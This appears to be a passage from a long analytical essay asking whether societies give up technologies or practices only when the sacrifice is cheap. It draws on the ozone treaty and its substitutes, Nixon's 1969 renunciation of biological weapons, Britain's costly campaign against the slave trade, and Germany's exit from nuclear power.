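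Before 1987, the average substitute appeared in 5.4 patents and about two articles a year. Between 1988 and 1992, it appeared in 21 more patents a year, relative to the pollutants. Up to 1995, it appeared in roughly 13 more articles a year.

Dugoua also used a method called synthetic control. She grouped the 14 substitute molecules together and compared them with a weighted average of pollutants, choosing the weights so that the average closely tracked the substitutes in the years before the treaty. The table shows her estimates and the simple change over time.

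| Comparison | Rise in patents | Rise in articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after 1987, without a comparison group | 551% | 594% |
| Against the 28 most similar pollutants | almost 400% | 576% |
| Against a weighted blend of pollutants (synthetic control) | 135% | 177% |

The lowest figures are probably the most reliable, because about 40 per cent of the patents name more than one molecule, and a method that follows each molecule separately counts those patents more than once. The synthetic control method counts each patent only once. Even by that method, the treaty added 84 patents and 49 articles a year, and patenting more than doubled.

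This evidence would be weak if firms had made their discoveries before the treaty and kept them secret. Dugoua argues that such firms would have rushed to apply for patents as soon as the treaty was signed, before competitors working on the same molecules could. She found no such rush in monthly applications after September 1987. Applications rose gradually, and the increase over the comparison group became statistically significant only in 1989. Moreover, 87 per cent of the 566 firms that patented substitutes after the treaty had never done so before, and these newcomers accounted for 43 per cent of the patents.

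The test is strong evidence against a hidden breakthrough, but it does not rule out a head start. In the weeks after the signing, DuPont and Allied, another large American chemical company, each applied for patents that later inventors cited heavily. Dugoua accepts that the two companies probably had an early lead in some technologies. But most of their patents date from after 1989. Sunstein is therefore right that American firms had begun the work, though they were far from finishing it.

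The treaty's effect is harder to separate from that of other news in the same period. In March 1988, six months after the signing, scientists firmly attributed the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs, and the public became more alarmed. To check whether consumer pressure could explain the patents, Dugoua looked at six substitutes that consumers never encounter, such as chemicals for large industrial chillers. Patenting rose for almost all of those too. But the science could also have increased patenting by convincing firms that governments would soon tighten the limits. Her estimates include the effects of the stricter limits of 1990 and 1992 and of the American law that put them into force, so they measure the effect of the whole course of regulation, not the 1987 treaty alone.

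Her list of molecules may also exaggerate the effect. Most of it comes from a report written a year after the treaty, when researchers had begun to concentrate on the most promising candidates. Patents on those would tend to rise in any case. But the structure of CFCs left chemists few candidates, so this bias is probably small.

Patents also miss much of what replaced CFCs. Only about 15 per cent of the former uses of ozone-depleting chemicals switched to HFCs, according to Andersen and colleagues. In the rest, people used other technology, prevented leaks or did without. C2ES (2015), an American climate policy organisation, gives a similar figure and notes that these other solutions were typically not patented. Some were old and simple, but others were new. AT&T announced a water-based way to clean electronics in January 1988, and a group of electronics firms developed soldering that needed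 no cleaning, partly inspired by engineers at a Ford plant in Brazil. Garages began to recover and reuse the CFC-12 in car air conditioners, and within a year of the equipment for this being ready, garages and other buyers had spent more than $2 billion on it. Dugoua's counts may therefore understate the response to the treaty.

### Low cost and low expected cost

Dugoua thinks governments agreed to what industry expected to be able to do, rather than signing an expensive treaty and getting lucky. In 1987 firms could achieve large reductions cheaply by recycling CFCs, using them more efficiently and switching the easy applications. Each further reduction would cost more, and nobody knew how much more. A cut of 50 per cent was therefore modest, and negotiators had tried and failed to get a complete ban. The cost was low only in the sense that people expected to bring it down with enough research,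 which they still had to do.

She calls the treaty a small but binding first step. It forced firms to experiment, which lowered the expected cost of the next reduction, so governments could then agree to a limit that had been out of reach. Trade restrictions on countries outside the treaty made the first step credible. Because the limits applied to all the main producers, a firm that invested in substitutes did not have to fear that competitors would keep selling cheap CFCs.

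In Barrett's example of 100 countries, induced innovation gets every country to make a hard cut only if it lowers the cost far enough. Suppose each country can make an easy cut at a cost of 1 and a hard cut at a cost of 5, and each cut gives every country a benefit of 2. All 100 make the easy cut, even without a treaty, but only three sign a treaty to make the hard one. If experience with the easy cut lowers the cost of the hard one to 1.5, all 100 make that cut as well. If it lowers the cost only to 3, the treaty shrinks to two members.

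The example also raises a problem for Dugoua, because the treaty seems to add nothing if every country would make the easy cut by itself. She replies that countries took almost no costly action alone before 1987. They did ban aerosols, but this cost them practically nothing and had no visible effect on research into the 14 molecules. Those molecules were meant for foams, refrigeration and solvents, so a ban on sprays gave nobody a reason to develop them. A limit apparently induces innovation only if it applies to the uses that need the innovation.

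The timing casts some doubt on the next step in her argument. The parties agreed to a full phase-out in London in June 1990, little more than a year after patents began to rise. Progress on substitutes may already have lowered expected costs by then, and ICI's discovery that it could profit from them fits this account. But the evidence against CFCs had also become much stronger since 1987, which raised the expected benefit of a ban. We can't tell from patent counts which mattered more to the decision.

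### How accurate were the cost forecasts?

If commitment lowers costs in ways nobody anticipates, cost forecasts made before a limit is set should turn out too high. Hammitt (2000), in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, checked this for CFCs in the United States by comparing forecasts of the marginal cost (the cost of avoiding one more unit of CFC use) with later estimates based on market prices.

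The forecasts from May 1986, before the treaty, were much too high for CFC-11 and CFC-12, the main CFCs in foams, sprays and cooling equipment, and slightly too low for CFC-113, the solvent. Forecasts published in August 1988, less than a year after the treaty, appear to have been too low overall.

The first of these results fits the commitment view but does not prove it. A forecast can be too high because firms later invent something or because forecasters overlooked existing methods, such as recycling. The 1988 result fits the view less well. By then forecasters knew about the treaty and could account for the research it would prompt, but they seem to have expected too much from that research. Governments tightened the limits in 1990 and 1992, which may have pushed firms into more expensive reductions than forecasters expected.

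Hammitt's findings also qualify Sunstein's statement that the phase-out cost the United States even less than the EPA's forecast of $21 billion. Both could be right, because the total can be low even when the last few reductions are expensive. But the marginal cost was lower than people feared in 1986 and higher than they hoped in 1988, so the claim that giving up CFCs cost less than every prediction is wrong about the marginal cost.

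CFCs support Simpson's view that forecasts of regulatory costs are inaccurate more than they are biased. Harrington and his co-authors found that forecasts were consistently too high for rules with economic incentives, but the 1988 CFC forecasts were too low even though the United States used such an incentive, a tax on ozone-depleting chemicals. A government considering an early limit should therefore not count on later innovation to bring costs below its forecast, especially if the forecast already assumes savings from innovation.

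### Uses that were slow to change

The same treaty covered uses with good substitutes and uses with poor ones, so we can see how much a commitment achieves when the technical problem is hard.

Hairspray and asthma inhalers both used CFCs as a propellant. American companies replaced the CFCs in hairspray within a few years of the first warning, mostly before any law required it. But patients breathe in the propellant from an inhaler, so each new version needed medical testing, and the treaty's members exempted inhalers from the ban for years after 1996. Companies eventually developed inhalers without CFCs, and the most cited patent in Dugoua's collection is for an asthma spray that combines the drug salbutamol with HFC-134a. The commitment created a substitute for inhalers, but slowly, and patients would have suffered if governments had applied the general deadline to them.

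Halons, related chemicals used to put out fires, seemed at least as difficult. Yet the parties ended halon production in 1994, two years before they ended production of any other ozone-depleting chemical. Andersen and colleagues explain that 90 per cent of halon emissions came from testing and training, which fire services and armed forces could largely stop. Experts also showed that water sprinklers could safely protect most electronic equipment. For the few uses without a proven alternative, such as fighting fires on aircraft, operators relied on recycled halon. Separating the essential uses from the rest made a quick ban possible before anybody had a full replacement.

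Methyl bromide was the hardest case. Farmers injected the gas into soil before planting to kill worms, fungi and weeds, and exporters fumigated cargo with it. The parties added it to the treaty in 1992 and later agreed that industrial countries would stop using it by 2005. No single alternative killed as many pests as reliably, and the best choice varied with the crop, soil and climate. The treaty therefore allowed "critical use" exemptions where growers had no feasible alternative, and it excluded quarantine fumigation of cargo from the phase-out. American strawberry growers kept using methyl bromide under these exemptions for about a decade after the deadline.

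Methyl bromide is evidence that a firm deadline does not always produce a good substitute in time, but the strength of that evidence depends on why the exemptions lasted. Growers who expect an exemption have less reason to pay for research or accept a smaller harvest, so the exemptions may have slowed the search for alternatives. Strawberry growers were also well organised and could lobby for exemptions. Poor substitutes, weak commitment and political influence could each explain the slow phase-out, and we cannot tell from the history of the exemptions how much each contributed. Use did eventually fall a long way, which probably would not have happened without a limit.

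### When the substitute does harm: HFCs and Kigali

HFCs solved the problem the treaty was meant to address, because they contain no chlorine and do almost no damage to ozone. But they are powerful greenhouse gases, and the warming they could cause grew with demand for air conditioning.

HFCs were still an improvement on CFCs. CFC-12 warms the climate about 10,200 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide, and HFC-134a roughly 1,400 times. A team led by the Dutch scientist Guus Velders estimated in 2007 that giving up ozone-depleting chemicals would avoid emissions equivalent to about 11 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2010, five to six times the annual reduction that the Kyoto Protocol aimed for. Leaving CFCs was clearly right, even though the harm from HFCs was a reason to improve on them.

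Part of the harm was avoidable. An international assessment in 2005 found that firms could use HFCs even where environmentally better alternatives were available. At the time, the Montreal Protocol limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer but not HFCs, so it gave companies no reason to prefer a replacement that also spared the climate. A limit directs research towards avoiding the harm it covers, and firms may accept other harms in order to avoid that one.

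In 2007 the parties accelerated the phase-out of HCFCs, the first time they had used the treaty to protect the climate. Another paper by Velders's team, in 2009, showed how much warming a limit on HFCs could prevent, and in 2016 the parties agreed to the Kigali Amendment, which requires countries to phase down HFCs. The amendment repeated the pattern of the original treaty in some respects. By then chemical companies had developed hydrofluoroolefins, which break down quickly in the air and warm the climate far less, and they held patents on uses of some of the new alternatives. C2ES warned that an increase in such patents could make the transition more expensive.

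Kigali therefore gives some support to both explanations. Governments acted when a better substitute was already coming on to the market, as the cheapness view would predict. But firms had developed that substitute after governments, especially in Europe, began restricting HFCs in particular uses. IGSD's *HFC Phasedown Under the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2025) argues that a fast phase-down would cost less than a slow one, which extends the commitment view from whether governments set a limit to how quickly they tighten it. IGSD, an environmental institute in Washington that employs two of the 2018 history's authors, has campaigned for faster action, so its forecast deserves the same caution as industry's. But a slow schedule does have one clear drawback, which is that every new air conditioner that runs on an HFC will need servicing for years, and its owner will want to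 keep buying the old chemical.

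## Whether giving up biological weapons was cheap

A country that gives up one weapon may already own another that can replace it, whereas firms that gave up CFCs needed another chemical or another way of working. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which use germs to kill or sicken people, animals or crops. He did not ask any other country to do the same in return. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, which are poisons that living things make. Giving up these weapons looks like an easy choice for a country with thousands of nuclear weapons if germ weapons were as useless as officials claimed, but historians disagree about whether they were.

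### What the United States had built

The American programme began in 1942 and continued after the Second World War. In *Biological warfare* (2000), a review of Ed Regis's history of the programme in Issues in Science and Technology, the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker attributes its survival to bureaucratic momentum and fear of covert attack. By the late 1960s the Army had a stockpile of lethal agents and of incapacitating ones, which make people ill but seldom kill them. It had loaded many of these agents into munitions and had run large trials on land and at sea.

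For years the U.S. government thought biological weapons were worth having. The National Security Council's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 435th NSC Meeting* describes a policy dating from 1956 under which the United States would be prepared to use chemical and biological weapons wherever they made its forces more effective. Any use needed the president's approval (Mauroni 2014, *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*). The Kennedy administration then took a new interest in incapacitating agents for limited wars. The United States already had a large nuclear arsenal, so having a substitute did not by itself lead to restraint.

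### The 1969 review

Wright (1990), in *Preventing a Biological Arms Race*, describes how opposition grew in the late 1960s. Thousands of scientists petitioned President Lyndon Johnson in 1967, and many countries objected to the American use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam. In 1968 a nerve gas test in Utah went wrong and killed about 3,000 sheep. Nerve gas is a chemical weapon, but the government ran its chemical and biological work as one programme. In 1969 a Senate committee voted to cut all $16 million the government had requested for offensive research on both.

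In April 1969 Melvin Laird, Nixon's Secretary of Defense, asked for a review because he was worried about the structure of the programmes, the policy behind them and the government's public position. Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered the study in May in *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (1969). It ran late because the Defense Department was slow to contribute. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group finished the main report, *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), on 10 November. Nixon discussed it with his advisers on 18 November and announced his decision a week later.

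Officials considered four options for biological weapons:

- keep a full arsenal, including lethal agents
- keep only incapacitating agents
- keep no arsenal, but continue research on both attack and defence
- limit research to defence

Laird's office recommended research for defence only. A senior State Department official advised the Secretary of State to support Laird. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, reported that a committee of scientists had concluded that the United States should renounce all offensive biological warfare and destroy its stocks.

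The Joint Chiefs of Staff were the only likely dissenters. According to the National Security Council's *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, the Chiefs might want lethal agents as a possible deterrent and incapacitating agents for certain targets, such as beaches before a troop landing. The main split over usefulness was therefore between the Defense Department's civilian leaders and its senior officers.

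Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government on arms control, doubts that even the officers wanted the weapons much. He said in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, that Fort Detrick, the Army's biological weapons laboratory, had great trouble interesting any of the services in its products. Commanders need to know how many aircraft a mission requires, and for most agents nobody could tell them. He thinks the Joint Chiefs simply disliked the precedent of giving anything up.

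Meselson also said he did not think the services had ever formally adopted a biological weapon. He was recalling events from more than fifty years earlier, and this is hard to reconcile with Tucker's account of a stockpile of filled munitions. But Meselson's claim that the services had little enthusiasm for such weapons fits the papers from 1969, in which no agency argued strongly for keeping the arsenal.

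### Why the sacrifice looked small

In October 1969, National Security Council staff concluded in a Top Secret summary of the review that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". Their effects were hard to predict and to confine to a target. Retaliating with them would also be slow, because the United States would have to notice a germ attack, work out who was responsible, strike back and then wait for the enemy to fall ill. Such a response would probably achieve nothing on the battlefield. Incapacitating agents might help in a first strike on a poor country with no defences and no means of escalating, but not in retaliation.

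The United States could also reverse the decision. Staff pointed out in Kissinger's talking points that, with continued research and a production plant kept ready, the country could quickly start making the weapons again. Nixon might also have lost some of what he gave up anyway, because Congress was already trying to cut its funding.

Keeping the weapons, by contrast, had become politically damaging. The Council's staff thought that a full arsenal would have "unacceptable" political consequences and bring no military advantage. Public disgust and foreign criticism therefore influenced the decision by increasing the political damage of keeping the weapons. This makes it hard to separate the cheapness view from the view that norms sustain restraint. If nobody had objected to germ weapons, the government might have kept a few in case they proved useful.

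Nuclear weapons played a smaller part in the written argument than one might expect. The staff said lethal germ weapons would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war, but they discussed nuclear deterrence mainly when considering chemical weapons. Nixon kept the chemical arsenal, although its opponents argued that the nuclear threat was enough to deter a chemical attack and might even be more credible if the United States had no gas of its own.

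Officials treated gas differently from biological weapons because they could describe a use for it. Gas acts quickly, and retaliating with it would force enemy troops to fight in the same masks and heavy clothing as the Americans. Nuclear weapons were available as a substitute for both, but they were enough to replace only biological weapons, which seemed to have little use of their own.

### The evidence that the weapons worked

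Tucker, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls the public reasons for Nixon's decision to end the American biological weapons programme "demonstrably false". The administration said that these weapons were unpredictable, potentially uncontrollable and capable of starting global epidemics. But extensive field trials had shown that the agents behaved fairly predictably in many conditions, and that an attack on a whole city's population was feasible. None of the agents in the American arsenal passed from person to person, so they could not have started epidemics. Tucker notes that Nixon ended the programme just when it had succeeded, after 25 years of work.

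If the weapons worked, Nixon needed another reason to give them up. Tucker finds it plausible that American planners feared poorer countries would use biological weapons as a cheap counter to the American nuclear arsenal. On this account, the United States renounced the weapons to mislead those countries into thinking that such weapons were not worth pursuing.

People had argued for years that the United States should not develop cheap weapons of mass destruction. Meselson says the argument occurred to him in 1963, when a colonel at Fort Detrick told him that germs would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear bombs. He thought this was an excellent reason not to develop them, because the United States benefits when weapons of mass destruction are too expensive for almost anyone else to afford. Wright reports that another writer made the same case in 1964. Han Swyter, a former Defense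 Department adviser, repeated it at a scientific meeting in October 1969, a month before Nixon's announcement.

Tucker and the officials disagree less than they appear to. Tucker's evidence is about whether the weapons could kill large numbers of people. The Council's staff accepted that they could, and described lethal agents as weapons for use against whole populations. But the staff denied that this ability was useful to the United States, which could already destroy cities with nuclear bombs.

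The secret papers are also evidence against a deliberate bluff. If officials had privately thought the weapons were reliable and useful, they would probably have said so in a Top Secret summary for their colleagues. Instead, the staff made much the same complaints about reliability and control as Nixon made in public. They may have underrated the trials, but they seem to have believed what they wrote. However, Nixon's warning about global epidemics does not appear in the October summary, so his public case was exaggerated in at least one respect.

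Other motives are better documented. Wampler (2001) reports in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* that Laird asked for the review because he expected more public criticism, and that DuBridge urged the White House to publicize the decision widely. The day after the announcement, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that President Johnson could not have achieved it.

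The wish to discourage poorer countries is mostly an inference. Meselson made the argument, and he had Kissinger's attention because they were friends from Harvard and Meselson wrote papers for him on the subject. But nobody has shown that the argument persuaded Nixon, and neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs. Wright wrote in 1990 that the precise reasons for it "remain obscure". The government has since released many of its papers on the decision, which make the official arguments much clearer but don't show how much weight Nixon gave to each.

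Even if Tucker is right about the message, the United States gave up little. A country with the best nuclear and conventional forces has the most to gain from a world without cheap alternatives to them. A country that has no nuclear weapons, and no ally that promises to use them on its behalf, gives up more by accepting the ban. It might want biological weapons because they are a cheap alternative, which is also why the United States did not want it to have them.

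Mauroni, a former Army chemical officer, gives a different reason to think the sacrifice was real. He argues that chemical and biological weapons deterred the other side from using them, strengthened outnumbered American forces and provided a step between conventional and nuclear war. This argument is reasonable for chemical weapons, and some officials made it in 1969. It is weaker for biological weapons, because a weapon that takes days to work is little help to an army that is about to lose a battle.

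### The weapons that Nixon kept

Nixon's decision covered several types of weapon and treated them differently. Kissinger recorded most of it in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969). The table compares the decision on each type with what officials thought that type was good for.

| Type of weapon | What officials thought of its use | Decision |
|---|---|---|
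| Biological weapons | None clearly defined | Give up entirely, with research for defence only |
| Toxins | Little; the Joint Chiefs thought one incapacitating toxin worth research | Give up entirely (February 1970) |
| Incapacitating chemicals | Little, and the existing one did not work well | Never use first |
| Lethal chemicals | Deterring or answering a Soviet gas attack, though some thought nuclear weapons enough | Never use first, but keep an arsenal |
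| Tear gas and herbicides | Tear gas was helping American troops in Vietnam | No limit in this decision |

On the whole, the more useful officials thought a weapon was, the less Nixon gave up. Wright suggests the decision was partly a compromise, in which the administration satisfied some of its critics by renouncing the weapons with the least military value and kept the ones it was using in Vietnam.

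Tear gas is the best evidence for this. The Nixon administration gave up germ weapons partly to avoid political damage, but it accepted such damage to keep tear gas, which its soldiers wanted. The Council's staff wrote that American troops used tear gas together with lethal weapons, which made it easier to kill the enemy with fewer American casualties. They also knew that many countries thought this broke the Geneva Protocol of 1925, a treaty against using poison gas and germs in war. Nixon sent the Protocol to the Senate for approval, but with a statement that it did not cover tear gas or herbicides. When the United Nations voted on a resolution that it did cover them, only Australia and Portugal joined the United States in voting against.

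However, tear gas and herbicides were also the only weapons in the table that American forces were using at the time. Officers were used to them, and a ban would have forced troops to change how they fought in the middle of a war. Giving up biological weapons required no such change, because troops weren't using them. Collingridge would have expected the weapons in use to be harder to give up even if they were no more useful than the others. The administration also had the legal argument that police forces and farmers used the same chemicals at home. We therefore cannot tell from this case whether usefulness or existing use mattered more.

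Toxins are a better test, because officials disagreed about giving them up even though nobody was using them. Living things produce toxins, but chemists can also make some of them, so it was unclear whether the renunciation of biological weapons covered them. The State Department wanted to give up all toxins, the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep them all, and Laird wanted to keep only those that chemists made. According to Meselson, Kissinger recommended Laird's position, perhaps because he needed Laird's support on other matters. Nixon decided to give up all toxins.

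Meselson had argued for this in a paper he sent to Kissinger. He says Kissinger later told him, in cruder language, that nobody cared about toxins, and that only the section on "the authority and credibility of the president" had mattered to Nixon. That section borrowed from a newspaper editorial whose writer asked how a president who had renounced other terrible weapons could accept toxins.

This account is one man's memory of what another man told him. Wright gives a less personal reason for the decision: members of Congress had complained about the omission. Both accounts imply that Nixon gave up toxins because keeping them would have looked inconsistent. Consistency was easy for Nixon here because the armed forces hardly wanted toxins, and he did not extend it to tear gas.

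### A convention without inspections

Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons in August 1969. The Soviet Union wanted a single treaty that also covered chemical weapons, but in the spring of 1971 it agreed to deal with biological weapons separately. Wright thinks Nixon's renunciation may have helped persuade it. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members promise not to develop, produce or stockpile the weapons, but the treaty gives nobody the power to carry out inspections.

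Checking compliance would have been difficult anyway. Nixon's decision allowed research into offensive uses if it was needed to plan a defence. Wright observes that under such a rule, whether research is legal depends on its motive, and two laboratories could do the same experiments for opposite reasons.

The treaty's lack of inspections is easier to explain if the United States gave up little by renouncing biological weapons. Inspections matter most to a country that would fall behind if its rivals cheated. But American officials had concluded that their own germ weapons would be little help even if the Soviet Union used such weapons first. Soviet cheating might still be dangerous, but an American arsenal would not reduce the danger. Renouncing the weapons therefore put the United States at almost no disadvantage relative to a rival that kept them. This probably made it easier to sign without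 inspections, although no paper from the 1969 review puts it that way.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly expanded its programme, which became much larger than the American one had been. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, finally admitted that the offensive programme had continued for two decades after the signing.

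The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too. If a nuclear arsenal were enough to make biological weapons worthless, Soviet leaders would have had no reason to risk keeping them. They evidently saw giving them up as a bigger loss than American leaders did, and the American decision may have made the weapons more attractive, since the Soviet Union would be the only superpower that had any.

Another possible motive, according to Wampler, is that the Soviets never believed the United States had stopped. In 1964 a retired general who had run the American programme claimed that biological weapons could halt a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. The United States continued secret research for defence, and in 1975 a Senate investigation found that the CIA had kept a small stock of germs and toxins against Nixon's orders.

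The Soviet expansion was already under way when the CIA's stock was discovered, so the discovery cannot have started it, but it may have helped to justify it. Soviet leaders may have suspected the United States of cheating, hoped to get ahead of it, or both. Whatever their motive, they did not take the American renunciation as proof that the weapons were useless.

Regis calls Nixon's decision naive and "one of the grandest failures in recent political history", because the Soviet Union and some other members broke the treaty. Tucker replies in Issues in Science and Technology that this is much too harsh. He thinks many more countries would have tried to acquire the weapons if the United States had not discredited them by giving up its own. Nobody can test that claim, but to support his verdict, Regis would also have to show that the Soviet Union would have done less, or that the United States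 would have been safer, if the American programme had continued. The 1969 papers give little reason to think either is true.

Meselson believes that a treaty without inspections is still worth having. He told Statecraft about a conversation with a former Soviet negotiator, who asked him to imagine a committee deciding whether to start a secret weapons programme. Someone from the foreign ministry would ask what happens if other countries find out, because a head of state caught lying can no longer negotiate with them. The argument is sensible, but it did not stop the Soviet leaders from running a secret biological weapons programme.

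Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention. Issues in Science and Technology's *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention* describes a draft under which members would have declared certain sites and accepted visits, including short-notice investigations of suspected violators. In 2001 the George W. Bush administration rejected the draft after finding 37 serious problems with it. Officials argued that it would miss violators, create a false sense of security and burden American drug companies.

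Giving up the weapons had cost those companies nothing, but inspectors would have visited their factories. Meselson thinks their trade association exaggerated the burden. He recalls that Roy Vagelos, a former head of the drug company Merck, told him over lunch that he would have welcomed inspections, because a drug factory contains few secrets worth stealing. By then the United States had left the talks.

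## The view that societies sometimes accept large costs

In the cases so far, governments mostly gave up things they expected to manage without, such as CFC spray cans and weapons that their own officers hardly wanted. Britain appears to have knowingly given up something valuable in the nineteenth century, when it left the Atlantic slave trade and spent sixty years trying to make other countries leave it too. That is hard to explain if countries hold back only when they have little to lose. The slave trade was a business, not a technology, but Britain could have kept profiting from it, so the case tests whether a large sacrifice is possible at all.

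### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried 52 per cent of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic. British colonies, which relied on slave labour, grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar. Parliament nevertheless banned the trade in 1807, and in 1833 it passed a law to free the slaves in the colonies. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), Kaufmann and Pape describe Britain's campaign against the slave trade as the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that it cost Britain an average of 1.78 per cent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867. About 5,000 Britons also died in the campaign, mainly from disease in West Africa.

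| Source of loss | Per cent of national income (yearly average) |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal effort | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Customs duties no longer collected | 0.08 |
| Lost business in carrying slaves and supplying slavers | 0.55 |
| Lost exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Lost exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Lost business in carrying sugar | 0.23 |
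| Extra cost of sugar to British households | 0.24 |
| Total as published | 1.78 |

Most of this cost was trade that Britain gave up or lost to rivals, and direct spending was only a small part. In the 35 years after the ban, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly 25 per cent, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. By 1850 Britain's share of the world's sugar had fallen to 15 per cent.

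The estimate therefore depends on how British trade would have grown with slavery, which nobody can observe, and on what the merchants and ships that left the trade earned elsewhere, which is hard to trace. The items also add up to 1.95 per cent, not the published 1.78. The difference equals the entry for exports to West Africa, which the total may leave out to avoid double counting. But even half the published figure would be almost four times the average of 0.23 per cent of national income that rich countries gave in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996.

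The historian Eric Williams made the more basic objection that slavery in the sugar islands was already in decline, so abolition suited British capitalism. If he were right, abolition would be another sacrifice that cost little. Kaufmann and Pape reply that historians have since discredited the argument, which is also hard to reconcile with sugar output reaching a new high in 1805.

Britons may not have known in 1807 how much banning the slave trade would cost. Abolitionist leaders played down the cost and expected other countries to follow quickly. Instead, slave traders switched to foreign flags, and ships carried an average of 525,000 slaves per decade across the Atlantic from 1811 to 1850. Because the ban cost more than expected, the decision of 1807 is weaker evidence that societies sometimes accept large costs than Britain's later persistence.

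The expense was obvious by 1833, when Parliament agreed to pay slave owners £20 million, about 5 per cent of GDP according to *The British War on Slavery* (2025) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. The sum looks small in the table only because Kaufmann and Pape spread it over sixty years. Officials expected the payment to require a 4 per cent rise in all taxes for a decade. At the peak of the campaign, around 1850, more than 14 per cent of the Royal Navy's ships were on patrol against slavers, with modest results. Opponents tried to end the patrols and failed. Marginal Revolution reports that the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan studied votes in Parliament and found that members supported the patrols mainly for ideological reasons.

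Britain also continued its campaign against the slave trade despite the relative cost, as it lost markets to countries that kept trading in slaves. Kaufmann and Pape suggest that acting alone may even have strengthened its resolve. Countries that share a task each ask whether they are paying more than their share, but British politicians came to see the campaign as a matter of national prestige.

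### Who wanted abolition, and who paid

The core of the movement was Protestant Dissenters, who belonged to churches outside the Church of England. Many of them believed that God would punish the whole nation for slavery. They also saw the planters as allies of the aristocrats and bishops who discriminated against Dissenters at home. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that abolitionists accepted the cost because they wanted to reform England, and that concern for distant strangers would not have been enough.

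The three largest Dissenting churches had just 3.5 per cent or so of English adults in 1807, and the abolitionist leader William Wilberforce could count on only about thirty committed members of the House of Commons. But the main parties needed the abolitionists. Conservatives wanted to look responsive to public opinion, and conceding abolition was easier for them than giving more people the vote or Catholics equal rights. After the electoral reform of 1832, no government could safely ignore Dissenters. They made up about 21 per cent of voters, while the gap between the two main parties was 4 to 16 per cent of the vote in the elections from 1835 to 1857.

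Kaufmann and Pape call this arrangement a "saintly logroll". In ordinary logrolling, politicians trade votes on each other's favourite issues. Here the ruling party accepts an expensive moral programme without getting reliable votes on other issues in return, but it gains legitimacy or avoids losing an election.

This explanation partly supports the cheapness view. Although abolition was expensive for Britain, the politicians who conceded it lost little themselves. The heaviest losses fell on planters and merchants, who had perhaps 20 to 36 firm supporters in the Commons before 1807 and fewer than 20 by 1833. Even so, Parliament gave the slave owners a very large side payment. Everyone else paid a little at a time, through taxes and higher sugar prices.

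The movement lost when ordinary people did notice the cost. Import duties protected sugar from the British colonies against cheaper sugar grown by slaves elsewhere, and cost British consumers at least £5 million a year. In 1841 abolitionists helped bring down a government that wanted to remove this protection, but Parliament removed it in 1846 after a popular campaign for free trade. Imports of slave-grown sugar rose sharply, and by the late 1840s ships were taking more than 78,000 slaves a year from West Africa, almost as many as at the height of the trade in the 1780s.

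Britain's restraint also came late. The slave trade had gone on for centuries and was flourishing when Parliament banned it. The harm was already known, and most Britons had long thought slavery immoral. The case shows that a country can abandon a profitable practice even after it has become entrenched, which is more hopeful than Collingridge's dilemma would suggest. But it doesn't show that people will give up as much to prevent a harm that may never happen.

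### Germany's exit from nuclear power

Germany chose to give up a major source of electricity to prevent such a harm. Its reactors supplied about a quarter of its electricity before 2011, and none had caused a disaster like Chernobyl. A government of Social Democrats and Greens had planned to close them all by 2022, but Angela Merkel's government postponed the last closures into the 2030s. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, an estimated 250,000 people protested in Germany. Within about three months of the accident, Merkel's government had decided to close eight of the seventeen reactors immediately and the rest by 2022.

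Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, estimated the cost of closing the reactors. They trained a model on hourly data from power plants, then used it to predict how much each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, even though Germany was building wind and solar power quickly. The researchers put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, or roughly €40 to €100 per resident. Most of this is the value they place on the increased risk of death from air pollution.

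An earlier version of the study, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), estimated a higher cost of about $12 billion a year. The often repeated figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year also comes from early versions, which Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes. That figure may be too high, since the published cost is lower and comes mostly from deaths.

The economists still conclude that policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the exit worthwhile. But the exit cost between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent of German national income, a much smaller sacrifice than Britain's.

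There is also little sign that voters knew about most of the cost. In a 2015 survey, 81 per cent of Germans supported the exit. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, gives several reasons for this support, including a protest movement that dates from the 1970s and memories of Chernobyl. People can easily picture a nuclear accident, but a death from air pollution is hard to trace to a particular coal plant. The exit also raised electricity prices, which people could see, but that was not the main cost. The survey is weak evidence that voters will knowingly accept a large loss, because the Germans who supported the exit may not have thought they were accepting one.

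Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made the cost of giving up nuclear power more obvious. The German government let the last three reactors run through the winter and closed them in April 2023. Kyllmann (2023), in *Two thirds of Germans against shutting down last nuclear power plants*, reports a YouGov poll from that month in which 26 per cent of respondents fully supported the exit. In another poll, reported in IANS's *Majority of Germans oppose imminent nuclear phase-out* (2023), a third of respondents thought closing the last reactors was right.

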